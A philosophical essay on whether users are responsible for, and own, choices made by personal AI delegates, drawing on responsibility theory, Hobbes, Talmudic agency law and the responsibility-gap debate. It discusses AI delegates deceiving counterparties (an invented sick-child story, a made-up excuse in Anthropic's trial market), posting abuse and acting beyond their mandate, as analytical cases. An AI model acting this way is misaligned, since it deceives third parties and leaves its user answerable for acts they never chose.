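# Moral responsibility for the choices of a personal AI delegate, and whether they are still the user's own

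## What a personal AI delegate does, and what it means to be responsible for a choice

A personal AI delegate is an AI system that acts in one person's name without asking them to approve each step. It may buy things, negotiate a price, accept or decline an appointment, or cast a vote. The person it acts for is the user, whom lawyers would call the "principal". The mandate is what the user has allowed the delegate to do, including any limits the user has set.

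When an estate agent signs for a client, the agent can explain the decision and take the blame if it was a bad one. A personal AI delegate is software, and on the usual view software cannot take blame. Some delegates also run on a model of what their user likes and tends to do, so a choice can look very much like the user's own although the user never made it. This raises two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the user has to answer for what the delegate does, including any promises it makes. The other is whether the delegate's choices are the user's own. They are separate questions because a person may have to answer for a choice that was not their own.

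### Advisers, tools, delegates and copies

The user of a personal AI delegate sets its purpose and limits beforehand, and the system later makes the particular choice. An adviser, by contrast, only recommends, and the user still decides. A tool under direct control does what the user makes it do at that moment. For example, a bidder who types €2,400 into an auction site has made that bid, whatever software transmits it.

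*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) uses two scales that help distinguish a delegate from an adviser. Authority is what a system may do for a person. A system with low authority can only make suggestions, one with moderate authority can carry out bounded tasks such as booking appointments, and one with high authority can commit the person to decisions, spend money and disclose information. Autonomy is how far the system starts things without an instruction. A system with a lot of autonomy but little authority makes suggestions unprompted, while one with a lot of authority but little autonomy acts only when the user asks. A delegate in the full sense has a good deal of both. The boundary between adviser and delegate is therefore a matter of degree, and changing a setting can move a product across it. For example, a shopping assistant that asks before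 it pays is an adviser, but it becomes a delegate if the user turns that confirmation off.

A personal AI delegate differs from an uploaded mind, which is a hypothetical copy of a whole mind running on a computer. An uploaded mind might itself be a person, and could then perhaps be responsible for the bargains it makes. A delegate need not be a person or a copy of a whole mind. Bonagiri and colleagues describe their cognitive digital twin as "a representation of a person, not the person", and they hold that its ethical importance does not depend on sentience.

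A delegate does not have to resemble its user. A generic shopping agent with a list and a price limit qualifies. A digital twin is a special kind of delegate, built on a model of one person's preferences and habits. *Who Owns My AI Twin?* (Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes twins, which represent a specific individual, from ordinary agents, which only do tasks. It also lists some of the competing names for twins (digital clones, doppelgängers, replicas), which overlap a good deal in meaning.

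Another term that matters for the philosophy is *personalised digital duplicate*, which means a partial, at least semi-autonomous digital recreation of a real person. "Partial" means that it reproduces only some of the person's attributes, such as their voice or way of making decisions. "Semi-autonomous" excludes a video-game avatar that a player controls, and "of a real person" excludes an invented AI pop star. A duplicate need not be a delegate. For example, a chatbot that imitates Jonathan Swift is a duplicate, but it doesn't conduct any business for him.

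Bonagiri and colleagues describe a cognitive digital twin as a computational representation of a specific person's cognitive states, dispositions or processes. It changes as new data about the person come in, and is meant either to model, predict or simulate that person's thinking or to act as their proxy. They illustrate each purpose with an invented person. Diego is a patient with depression and anxiety whose clinic uses a model of him to forecast, for example, whether involving his family would help or would break his trust. He never interacts with the system himself. Maya leads a design team and buys a twin built from her emails, calendar and past decisions. It drafts her replies, negotiates her schedule and attends minor meetings, but it also commits her to deadlines she would have questioned.

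The clinic simulates Diego, while Maya's twin acts as Maya, so only Maya has a delegate. A simulation can be badly wrong about Diego, and can harm him if his therapist or an insurer trusts it, but it doesn't bind him to anything. In practice the two purposes overlap, because a twin that speaks for Maya has to estimate what she would say.

What the delegate should estimate is a separate question. A copying delegate does what the user, as they are now, would choose. An idealising delegate uses some procedure to work out what the user would want if better informed or more reflective, and does that. Suppose a man wants to save money but buys gadgets late at night. A copying delegate would buy the gadget for him, while an idealising delegate would not. He could disown either result the next morning, though for different reasons.

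### Lena and the cargo bike

Lena wants a second-hand cargo bike. She lets her delegate negotiate with sellers and spend up to €3,000. She also lets it vote for her in her tenants' association. The delegate finds a bike, exchanges messages with the seller, agrees on a price below the limit and pays. In the same week, it votes on a motion in the association. Lena hears about all of this afterwards.

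The purchase mostly concerns Lena's own money. The negotiation involves a stranger, who relies on what the delegate writes. The vote affects her neighbours, who have to live with the result and may have thought they were making the decision with Lena.

### What such systems do in late 2026

Lena's arrangement is slightly ahead of what people can buy. The closest thing to it is *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they liked to bargain. Claude agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without human approval. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and honoured the results of one, in which the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then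 met and handed over the goods.

Anthropic gave volunteers $100 each to trade with colleagues through AI agents, though it says the set-up does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents. One agent bargained the price of an old folding bike down from $75 to $65 in the voice of a luckless cowboy, as its user had asked. Another bought its user the exact snowboard he already owned. The snowboard purchase is more instructive because the agent had his taste right but still made a choice he would probably not have made.

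Commercial products are more cautious. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service, launched on 13 November 2026, through which the company's personal agents, or "dots", can pay with a user's card. It went first to Pro subscribers in the United States, and every purchase requires a security check. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*, users can review the items and the total and approve a purchase with their face or a fingerprint. A dot that waits for that approval is still an adviser at the moment of payment, even though it can carry out the payment. OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve kinds of purchases in advance, which would make the dot a delegate. In June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) had reported similar plans for spending caps, merchant restrictions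 and approval rules for agents that would eventually pay without a manual checkout. Walmart already lets customers give an agent a very simple mandate by capping its spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026).

Most shoppers do not yet want an agent to buy things without their review. In a survey by the identity-management company Okta, reported by Digiday, 31% said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it, and 67% said they were unlikely to. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* gives a much lower figure, with only 6% of consumers willing to let an agent buy on its own, though more than half would let one search and compare. The wording of the questions may explain much of that difference. The example of Lena delegating her vote in the tenants' association is an extrapolation from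 these shopping products.

### Six things "responsible" can mean

Suppose the seller feels cheated, or a neighbour is angry about the vote, and asks whether Lena is responsible. In the weakest sense, she is responsible because she helped cause the outcome: nothing would have happened if she hadn't switched the delegate on. But that settles little about whether she is to blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are to blame for it.

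The usual starting point for the moral readings of "responsible" is the distinction between attributability and accountability that the philosopher Gary Watson drew in 1996. An act is attributable to a person when it reflects her own values or character. Levy's summary in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* is that the act expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. A person is accountable for an act when she is open to blame, resentment or sanction for it. Because sanctions hurt, accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. Watson allows that a wretched upbringing might temper the blame we direct at a cruel person, even when the cruelty is plainly her own.

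In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argued that a complete theory of responsibility needs a third notion, answerability. A person is answerable for an act if they can rightly be asked to justify it. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, links attributability to a person's character, answerability to their judgement, and accountability to their regard for others.

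Liability and ownership also matter once money and software are involved. Liability is having to bear the cost of an act, with or without fault. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* distinguishes this from having to answer for the act, and insists that whoever calls a person to answer must be ready to listen. A person owns a choice when it is their own and not merely charged to them, and theories differ over whether that takes endorsement or something else. Jurcys and colleagues use "ownership" in another sense when they argue that people should be the legal owners of their AI twins. Even if Lena legally owned her twin, it would still be an open question whether the twin's vote was her own choice.

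Each of the six can occur without the next:

- Causal involvement without attributability: a toddler taps "buy" on a parent's phone. The order goes through and reveals nothing about the toddler's values.
- Attributability without answerability: the mother of a serial killer cannot stop caring for him, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker, who uses this case, thinks her love shows who she is but does not rest on reasons she could offer.
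- Answerability without accountability: every year George misses his wife Martha's hints and gives her carnations, which she dislikes. In Shoemaker's telling she can fairly be disappointed in his judgement, but she does not resent him or seek to punish him.
- Accountability without liability: a neighbour breaks a promise to help with a house move. Resentment is fair, and no bill follows.
- Liability without ownership: the owner of a car has to pay the parking fine that a friend ran up.

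In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) replies to Shoemaker that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She argues that attributability alone is too broad a standard, because obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what a person with it does, yet nobody who knows about the disorder calls her a coward for staying indoors. Smith treats accountability as answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation. She changes the carnation story so that Martha finally loses patience and complains with open resentment. George is the same man doing the same thing, so it is hard to see how Martha's outburst could change the kind of responsibility he bears.

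That is a good objection to sorting kinds of responsibility by how other people react. It has less force against sorting them by what the person did, and Shoemaker does some of both. He also contrasts the carnations with a case in which George has affairs and so breaks a basic demand of the marriage. The dispute matters for Lena because, on Smith's view, a person is responsible only for what has a rational connection to her own evaluative judgements. The delegate's vote came from an estimate of Lena's judgement, and it is not clear that even an accurate estimate is the right sort of connection. Her decision to hand over the vote clearly has that connection, and the neighbours can ask her to justify it.

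### Control and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives two conditions for blame that philosophers usually acknowledge, each necessary and together sufficient. The person must have had enough control over the act, and she must have been suitably aware of what she was doing.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as control. Some require that the person could have done otherwise. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require only that the act came from the person's own mechanism and that this mechanism responds to reasons. A delegate's software may well adjust to reasons, such as a worn chain or a lower offer elsewhere, but it is much less obvious whether it could ever count as Lena's own mechanism.

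The knowledge condition has more parts. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a wall, a treadmill starts, and Mary, who was standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. There are four things he might have to be aware of before we can blame him:

- what he is doing (he may think the button is a light switch)
- the moral significance of doing it, or at least the features that make it wrong
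- the consequences
- that he had an alternative

Philosophers disagree about nearly all of these. For example, some say John must have foreseen a consequence as specific as a broken arm, while others say it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt.

Lena could end up in John's position. In Anthropic's market, one agent explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving to a new home, which Anthropic counts among the details the model made up. Suppose Lena's delegate tells the seller something similar, perhaps about a sick child, and the seller lowers the price out of sympathy. Lena is at work and doesn't know what the delegate has said, let alone that it was wrong. But if a general belief is enough, she may have had one when she set up the delegate, since she might well have thought that a haggling program could mislead somebody.

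Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and does not fully clear him. On this view, he is to blame for the fall because he is to blame for the earlier carelessness. Any blame Lena bears would similarly have to come from something she did or neglected when she wrote the mandate.

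Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, object to tracing blame back to earlier carelessness. They argue that the carelessness is itself an act, so John is to blame for it only if he realised, as he binned the booklet, that he was doing wrong and might end up dangerously ignorant. If he did not, we have to look for a still earlier fault, and blame becomes much rarer than we ordinarily suppose. Their opponents point to a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds it the wrong food. We blame her even though the danger is not on her mind at that moment. If Lena clicked through the delegate's settings without thinking about the person selling the bike, she would tend to be excused under Zimmerman's argument, but not if we judge her as we judge the babysitter.

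## When one party's act counts as another's

When a lawyer settles a case for a client, the settlement counts as the client's act, but whatever a friend does while holding somebody's place in a queue is the friend's own. The traditional explanation of the difference is authorisation. When one person gives another the right to act for them, acts done under that right count as the first person's.

### Actor and author

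The classic account is Thomas Hobbes's *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). According to *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* (2007), the chapter has no counterpart in earlier versions of his political theory. Hobbes needed it to explain how a crowd can act as one through a representative, but he begins with attorneys, deputies and the like. His vocabulary comes from the theatre, where *persona* meant a disguise or mask. The representative who speaks and acts is the actor, and the represented person, who owns those words and actions, is the author. Authority is the right to do an act, and the actor gets it by commission or licence from the person whose right it is.

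Lena has the right to spend her own money on a bike. If she passes that right to a representative, any purchase within the limits she sets is as much hers as if she had made it herself. Hobbes says that people who authorise a representative "without stint" own everything the representative does, while people who set limits own only what falls inside them. So a bike at €2,400 is Lena's purchase, but one at €3,400, above the cap she set, is not. Hobbes also says that if a representative who has bound himself to obey does something wrong on the orders of the person he represents, that person is the wrongdoer.

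Authorship in this sense does not depend on whether the representative resembles the author or guesses her wishes correctly. Lena could be the author of a vote she would never have cast. So "owning" an action, as Hobbes uses the term, is closer to being answerable for it than to the choice really being one's own.

Hobbes's account does not fully fit an actor that is software. He says that a bridge or a hospital cannot be an author, and neither can a child or a madman who lacks the use of reason. He says less about who can be an actor, but he assumes that an actor can take on obligations, because an agreement made on pretended authority binds the pretender. A software delegate that spends €3,400 cannot be bound in this way, so the actor is missing from the two parties Hobbes could hold to an agreement.

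How Lena gave the authority also matters. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), argues that merely using a system or accepting a platform's generic terms does not authorise it to act. Users must be able to decide which activities they hand over and to take the authority back. That seems right, and it means that a product's default settings could let a delegate act in Lena's name without her having authorised it.

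### Standing for and standing in for

The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed in 2015 that a proxy must both stand for something, by representing it, and be able to stand in for it, by acting or serving in its place. *Avatars as Proxies* (Sweeney, 2023) gives examples that meet only one of these conditions. The word "cup" represents a cup, but nobody can drink from it. Oat milk can take the place of cow's milk but doesn't represent it. The friend in the queue also takes the absent person's place without representing them, which is why nobody would hold the absent person responsible for the friend's behaviour.

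Sweeney claims that when both conditions hold, the represented person is responsible for what the proxy does. The clearest example in the paper is an imagined avatar that works as a living person's delegate. This digital twin keeps learning from the person's conversations and decisions, builds a predictive model from them, and acts on the model while the person is elsewhere. A telepresence robot doesn't qualify, because the person steering it is still the one acting.

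In one example, Bill cannot attend a council meeting, so John goes to vote as his proxy and picks a fight with another attendee. Sweeney says that the vote counts as Bill's action and Bill is responsible for its consequences, but that nobody could reasonably hold Bill responsible for the violence. The arrangement covered only casting the vote. Bill and John probably never stated this limit, since the history of proxy voting made it clear enough.

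Delegates have no such history, and it is harder to say what falls outside their task. If Lena's delegate votes in the tenants' association and then posts abuse in the association's chat, the abuse looks like John's fight. The story it invented about a sick child to get a lower price for the bike seems different, because Lena asked it to haggle and the story was a way of haggling. That case is closer to one in which Bill sends John to argue for a motion and John lies in the argument. Floridi's two conditions do not settle whether Bill has to answer for the lie, which seems to depend on what he told John to do and what he could have expected of him.

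Bill's choice of John may also reveal something about Bill. Sweeney thinks that a proxy can taint the person it represents even through acts outside the arrangement, and cites a video game in which the player's character commits a rape during a scene the player does not control. Playing it reflects badly on someone in a way that watching a film with a similar scene does not. Sweeney's explanation is that the player has chosen to be represented by such a character. If Lena picks a delegate because its maker advertises it as ruthless, her neighbours may think less of her before it has done anything. They would be judging her for choosing that delegate, and the choice is attributable to her.

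I find nothing in the two conditions themselves that gets us to responsibility.

Sweeney infers that gamers' characters are not full proxies from the fact that we do not hold gamers responsible for what their characters do. But if we must know who is responsible before we can say whether something is a proxy, we cannot use the proxy relation to work out who is responsible. Sweeney does offer some independent support, since we already hold people responsible for what their human proxies do, and employers answer in law for what their employees do. But the employer rule is mainly about who pays, so it supports liability, and an employer can be liable without being to blame.

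Another difficulty is that the relation depends on other people recognising it. In another version of the council story, John attends for so long that the members forget he represents Bill and treat him as a participant in his own right. Sweeney suggests that Bill's responsibility may then lapse. But suppose the bike seller believes that Lena is typing the messages herself. The seller doesn't recognise any proxy, yet it would be odd if Lena were less responsible because the seller mistook her delegate for her.

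Recognition can also produce too much responsibility. Sweeney warns that a company might set up avatars of its employees to have a human to blame when things go wrong. Even if everyone in the company recognised the avatars as the employees' proxies, an employee who had no real say in the matter would be a scapegoat. So responsibility seems to depend mostly on voluntary authorisation. Even a voluntarily authorised proxy must often act without knowing what the person would have done, which is Sweeney's main worry about avatars.

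### Part, extension or instrument

A proxy is separate from the person it represents, but someone might say that a good delegate is part of its user, roughly as a hand is. People do not authorise their own hands, so on this view Lena would not need to have given a mandate, and the abuse in the chat would be as much hers as the vote. That is hard to accept. People also do not answer for everything their hands do, since a hand can jerk in a spasm. Anyone who holds this view still has to say which of the delegate's acts are like deliberate movements and which are like spasms, which raises the question of control again.

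Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, defend a similar but more careful view. They ask whether a chatbot modelled on someone is a counterfeit, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested, or could be a genuine extension of that person. They start from Derek Parfit's theory that what matters in survival is psychological connection, meaning the memories, intentions, beliefs and traits that link a person at one time to a person at another. In Parfit's thought experiment, a machine scans and destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Karpus and Strasser imagine a slightly faulty machine that changes the traveller's favourite ice cream on one trip and turns an astrophysicist into a flat-Earther on another. The original person does not stop existing at any exact point along this range. They take this to show that continued existence can come in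 degrees, which leaves room for a replica to extend a person without being identical to them.

Replicas can already be fairly convincing. A team that included Strasser and Dennett trained the language model GPT-3 on Dennett's writings. Karpus and Strasser report that even experts had difficulty telling the model's answers to philosophical questions from Dennett's, and that non-philosophers did no better than chance. But sounding like Dennett takes much less than being connected to him in Parfit's sense.

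If the extension view is right, a delegate's vote might be more or less Lena's own, depending on how closely the delegate is connected to her psychology. But that connection is a poor basis for holding her answerable. Karpus and Strasser describe an art project in which the Berlin collective Laokoon reconstructed a woman's life from five years of her Google searches and had an actress play her. The woman found the result strikingly accurate in many places. If somebody built a bot from the same data and it began insulting strangers, she would not have to answer for the insults, however characteristic they were, because she had not sent the bot to do anything. Lena, however, can be asked why she sent a generic shopping agent to deal with a seller, even though the agent resembles nobody.

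Köhler's *Instrumental Robots* (2020) offers a view on which resemblance does not matter. Köhler grants that some AI systems, even a program that plays the board game Go, are agents in a thin sense: they represent their surroundings, have goals, and act to bring the surroundings into line with those goals. But they are "minimal agents", like animals and young children, and lack whatever it takes to be responsible. The philosopher Sven Nyholm had argued that people who supervise such systems collaborate with them, so we should look to the ethics of acting together. Köhler replies that the systems lack the capacities that collaboration requires. People use them as instruments, much as they use animals, and are responsible because of that use.

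John's fight looks different on this view. If a guard dog bites a visitor, we ask whether the owner should have trained it better or kept it on a lead, not whether the dog exceeded its authority, since it never had any. Similarly, Lena could not dismiss the abusive messages by saying that her mandate covered only voting. She would have to show that she had used the delegate with reasonable care. This view is stricter than the proxy view because she must still answer for acts outside the mandate, but more lenient because she may have an excuse for a harmful act inside it.

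The instrument view seems the best of these for harm. It helps less with the vote, where the neighbours may want to know whether Lena has taken a position on the motion. Köhler limits the argument to moral responsibility for harmful outcomes. Authorisation at least explains why the vote counts. The two views are compatible, since a person can authorise a purchase and also use a dangerous instrument to make it.

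### The agent who should have refused

The Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic law and debate from late antiquity, addressed these problems much earlier. Its basic rule is that a person's agent is like the person. In Kiddushin 41b, available in the online library Sefaria, Rabbi Yehoshua ben Korḥa derives the rule from the Passover offering. In Exodus, God commands the whole assembly to slaughter the lamb, but only one member of each group does so, so the act must count for the others.

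The rule allows some room for error. If a farmer wants a fiftieth of his crop set aside for the priests and his agent sets aside a fortieth or a sixtieth, the gift is still valid. But in Hadran's *Kiddushin 42*, Rava holds that an heir whose agent accepted too small a share of an inheritance can object even to a small shortfall, because he sent the agent to help him, not to harm him.

The rule that an agent is like the sender has one large exception, which is that there is no agency for wrongdoing. If a man sends a competent adult to start a damaging fire, the person who starts it is liable. The rabbis explain this by asking whose words one should obey when the Master's conflict with the student's. The Master is God, and the student is the human being giving the order. The agent should have refused, and because he didn't, he acts on his own account.

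Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Shaliach for an Aveira* explains two ways to read this reasoning. Some medieval commentators thought that a sender must expect a decent agent to refuse, so the sender cannot have been serious and the appointment is void. On the other reading, the appointment stands but the guilt does not pass to the sender. The basis of the rule mattered in a later dispute about sending a known lawbreaker. The Rema, a sixteenth-century authority, cites the view that this creates a valid agency, because nobody would expect a lawbreaker to refuse. The Shakh, a later commentator, disagrees because he bases the rule on biblical verses, not on what the sender could expect.

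Even where the rule applies, a sender whom a human court exempts may still bear serious responsibility. Kiddushin 43a, on Sefaria, discusses a man who tells his agent to kill someone. The majority holds the killer liable and the sender exempt, but Shammai holds the sender liable, citing King David, who had Uriah killed through Joab. One explanation in the text is that both sides hold the sender liable under the laws of Heaven and disagree only about how severely.

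### Courtyards, children and software

On the usual view of software, an AI delegate cannot refuse out of obedience to God or to morality. The rabbis discussed a similar case with courtyards. A person can acquire an object because it is in their courtyard, and a thief can be liable for an animal found in his. In the Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Metzia Daf 10b*, the rabbis disagree about whether this is because the courtyard counts as its owner's hand or as an agent. The answer matters for a young girl, who has hands but cannot appoint an agent. She can acquire things through her courtyard only if it counts as a hand.

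If the courtyard is an agent, however, the thief's case looks like agency for wrongdoing, which is supposed to be impossible. Two rabbis reply by narrowing the rule:

- Ravina says that it applies only when the agent is himself subject to liability. A courtyard is not, so its owner is liable.
- Rav Samma says that it applies only when the agent can choose whether to carry out the task. People put things in a courtyard without its consent, so again its owner is liable.

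The two answers give different results when a priest, whom the law forbids to marry a divorced woman, sends an ordinary Israelite to betroth one for him. Ravina's answer makes the priest liable because the Israelite is not under the same prohibition, but Rav Samma's does not, because the Israelite could have declined. The rabbis also distinguish having no liability from having no money. A married woman or a slave who steals on someone's orders may be unable to pay, but would have to pay after a divorce or emancipation, and so is liable in a way that a courtyard is not.

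Under Ravina's test, an AI delegate is like the courtyard. It differs from a slave with an unpaid debt because it will never have to pay later. So if Lena told it to cheat the seller, she would be liable.

Rav Samma's test is less clear, because AI models do decline some requests. Universitas Scholarium's *The Long Hand*, a post by the operator of a service built on AI-simulated scholars, argues that these refusals do not count. It says that a real agent recognises a higher norm and chooses it over the order, and that present systems do not do this in a way that could be legally recognised as a choice. The post concludes that a delegate is its user's "long hand". This is a sensible rule for an operator to adopt, and the post admits that it is a guess about what courts will decide. But it adds a good deal to Rav Samma's words, which mention only the ability to do the task or not do it. Someone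 who took them literally might class a delegate that can decline as an agent, and then neither the delegate nor its user would be liable.

The Tosafists, medieval commentators whose notes are printed on the same page of Bava Metzia, consider a keeper who leads away an ox for a thief without knowing that it is stolen. They compare him to a courtyard, even though he could have said no, because he did not know there was anything to refuse. If this is right, a delegate that can decline but cannot recognise a wrong as a wrong would leave its user liable.

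By contrast, someone who sends a fire with a child is exempt in a human court and liable only under the laws of Heaven, according to the passage in Hadran. This is awkward for Ravina, since a child, like the courtyard, is not subject to liability. The Tosafists reply that a child cannot be an agent at all. Universitas Scholarium compares the rabbinic rules with the English doctrine of innocent agency, under which a person who commits a crime through a child is the principal offender, and says that the two traditions reach the same conclusion, but they differ in the case of the fire. An AI delegate resembles the courtyard in having no duties and the child in doing things that its sender did not do, and the Talmud does not say which resemblance should decide liability.

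In nearly all these cases, the sender also wanted the wrong done, whereas Lena only wanted a bike. The closest rabbinic parallel may be the rule about using property that belongs to the Temple, one of the few offences for which the Talmud allows agency. The sender is liable and has to bring the guilt-offering if the agent follows instructions, but the agent is liable if he departs from them. A delegate that invents a sick child after Lena has told it to be honest has departed from its instructions, but it cannot take on the liability that the rule would give it.

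## The responsibility gap argument, premise by premise

If a delegate departs from its instructions and cannot itself be liable, perhaps nobody is responsible for what it did. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone should be responsible but no one meets the conditions. This is worse than not knowing who is responsible because, as *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* points out, there is nobody to find. A society can sometimes fill a gap with a new rule, such as a law that names a responsible party.

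### The argument for a gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from how we usually divide responsibility for machines: the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, we blame the person who lit it, but if it explodes, we blame the manufacturer. In effect, the manufacturer gives the operator control by supplying a manual that describes what the machine will do.

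No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning while people use it. Matthias describes a lift system in an office tower that adjusts to traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted this wait. It also could not have removed such errors beforehand, because the system learns by making them. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child.

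The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon commits a war crime, Sparrow asked, who is responsible? He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the weapon itself, and rejected each of them. The reasoning that Matthias and Sparrow share is roughly this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over what caused it and could foresee it.
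2. Nobody controls or can foresee the particular acts of a learning machine, and that includes the people who build it and the people who use it.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Some of these acts do harm for which somebody ought to be responsible.
5. So there are harms for which somebody ought to be responsible and nobody is.

Matthias thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic, so morality and law would have to deal with the gap. But Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

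Lena's case illustrates the argument. While she was at work, her delegate told the seller of the bike a false story about a sick child. She did not choose the words and could not have predicted them. The company that makes the delegate has never heard of the seller, and the delegate cannot take blame. Yet the seller lost money because of the lie and seems entitled to resent somebody for it.

### When the delegate cannot tell what its user would do

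Matthias was concerned with people who do not know what their machine will do. A delegate also often cannot tell what its user would do, which Sweeney calls the epistemic gap. Suppose a proxy has strict instructions to vote for one candidate in a council election, and the candidate pulls out just before the vote. The instructions don't settle whether the proxy should abstain or choose someone else. The proxy may also be unable to tell what its user would do if the candidate stayed in the race but turned out to be a fraud.

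A human proxy fills such gaps with whatever evidence is available. A patient who wanted to donate her organs might also have agreed to leave her body to science, but perhaps not if she wanted a traditional funeral. The proxy can ask her relatives, and must then decide how much weight to give each of them. Sweeney doubts that decision software can do this reliably. Telling the delegate to do nothing when in doubt would not help much, since such small doubts come up all the time and failing to vote can also do harm.

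In Sweeney's view, the proxy arrangement already makes Lena responsible, and the danger is that she will have to answer for a vote she would never have cast. Matthias argues that a similar lack of knowledge relieves the human of responsibility, whereas Sweeney worries that it leaves the human with too much.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible". Matthias says he will mostly not distinguish moral responsibility from legal liability, and Sweeney also moves between the two. If we keep them separate, Lena can be answerable for voting through a delegate, and the vote can count as hers, even if she is not to blame for the delegate's choice of a replacement candidate.

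### Proxy gaps

Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, argues that a person who acts through an AI avatar lacks control as well as knowledge. These avatars represent a real person, who steers them some of the time. One example is an avatar that translates its user's speech as the user talks. Constantinescu thinks responsibility gaps arise even when the human is still partly involved.

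The argument depends on what Constantinescu calls the proxy-control paradox, in which the user has to give up control over a process to get more control over its outcome. Lena gets a cheaper bike by letting software haggle for her, so she does not choose what it says. The software also processes the situation and responds before she could step in, so she lacks the knowledge that blame requires. If nobody else had the control and knowledge either, there is a "proxy gap".

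Constantinescu compares the user to an airline pilot. When a plane crashes on autopilot, we don't blame the pilots until investigators have found out what happened. With an avatar, people are likely to skip the investigation because the avatar represents a particular person, who is the obvious one to blame. Bonagiri and colleagues have the same worry about digital twins, because the better the imitation, the more readily others take what the twin says as the person's own view. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for the result, in which a person takes the blame for a system they did not meaningfully control.

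A proxy gap does not open every time. Constantinescu gives four conditions under which the user is responsible after all:

- **Understanding:** the user knows that the software will shape, and often take over, what they say and do.
- **Personalisation:** the software draws on the user's own data, values and goals, and the user was able to choose between systems.
- **Veto:** the user can step in and stop the avatar.
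- **Outcome:** the system really does give the user more control over the result. It must not malfunction, and its maker must have explained the risks.

The personalisation condition looks wrong for delegates. It implies that Lena has an excuse if she sends a generic shopping agent to deal with the seller, and none if she sends one closely personalised to her. But sending an agent that has no information about how she treats people could be the more careless choice.

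The veto condition is more plausible, but it needs careful reading. Lena should not escape responsibility for what the delegate does next by turning off the setting that makes it ask before it acts. Constantinescu seems to allow for this, since the user need only be able to decide, at the start and at certain later steps, how much to hand over. Lena had that choice, unlike an employee whose company runs a twin of her with no such setting.

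### Foresight of the act and foresight of its kind

We often blame people for things they did not foresee in any detail. Someone who lends a car to a drunk friend does not know where or how the friend might crash. If blame required such detailed knowledge, hardly anyone would be to blame for an accident, whether or not it involved AI.

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets out a legal distinction between foreseeing a risk of harm, foreseeing the type of harm, and foreseeing how the harm comes about. In negligence cases, courts generally do not require the last of these. For example, a company that deploys a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent might lose people money, and that may be enough. The paper is about civil liability,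 but the moral question, which also divided philosophers over John and the treadmill, seems to have the same structure.

Matthias considers a weaker kind of foresight in a footnote. He imagines knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, and replies that this is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help with responsibility. It is no guarantee, but people can be careless about a risk without being certain of the result, and a manufacturer that knows the failure rate can act on it. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but sets this aside as "a different point". For a personal delegate, it is close to the main point, since Lena's own act was to choose a delegate and set it going.

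To count as foreseeing a harm, a person should have to foresee a fairly specific type of harm. Some members of the group that IMDA convened suggested a looser test. They said everybody now knows AI agents can behave unexpectedly, so everyone who makes or uses one has foreseen even its unexpected behavior and accepted the risk. But "something unexpected might happen" is true of every employee and every dog, and if it were enough, everyone would have foreseen everything. The group also noted that foreseeability would remain a problem until someone specified a type of harm. Lena's case passes the stricter test, because "it may mislead the seller" is fairly specific.

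### Tracing blame back to the decision to delegate

Control raises a similar difficulty. Lena had no control over the message when the delegate sent it, but she did a few days earlier, when she wrote the mandate. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think that people who believe in responsibility gaps have overlooked such indirect control. A drunk person may be unable to stop what they are doing, but they could have prevented it while sober. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing", and the same reasoning made John answerable for binning the operating booklet.

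Tracing can establish blame for a later outcome only if the person was at fault earlier. A driver whose drink somebody secretly spiked also lacks control at the wheel, but there is no earlier fault to trace the crash to. Lena can be blamed for the lie through tracing only if she delegated freely, could have foreseen that kind of harm, and delegated carelessly or otherwise wrongly. If she picked a delegate with a good record and told it to be honest, she does not meet the last condition.

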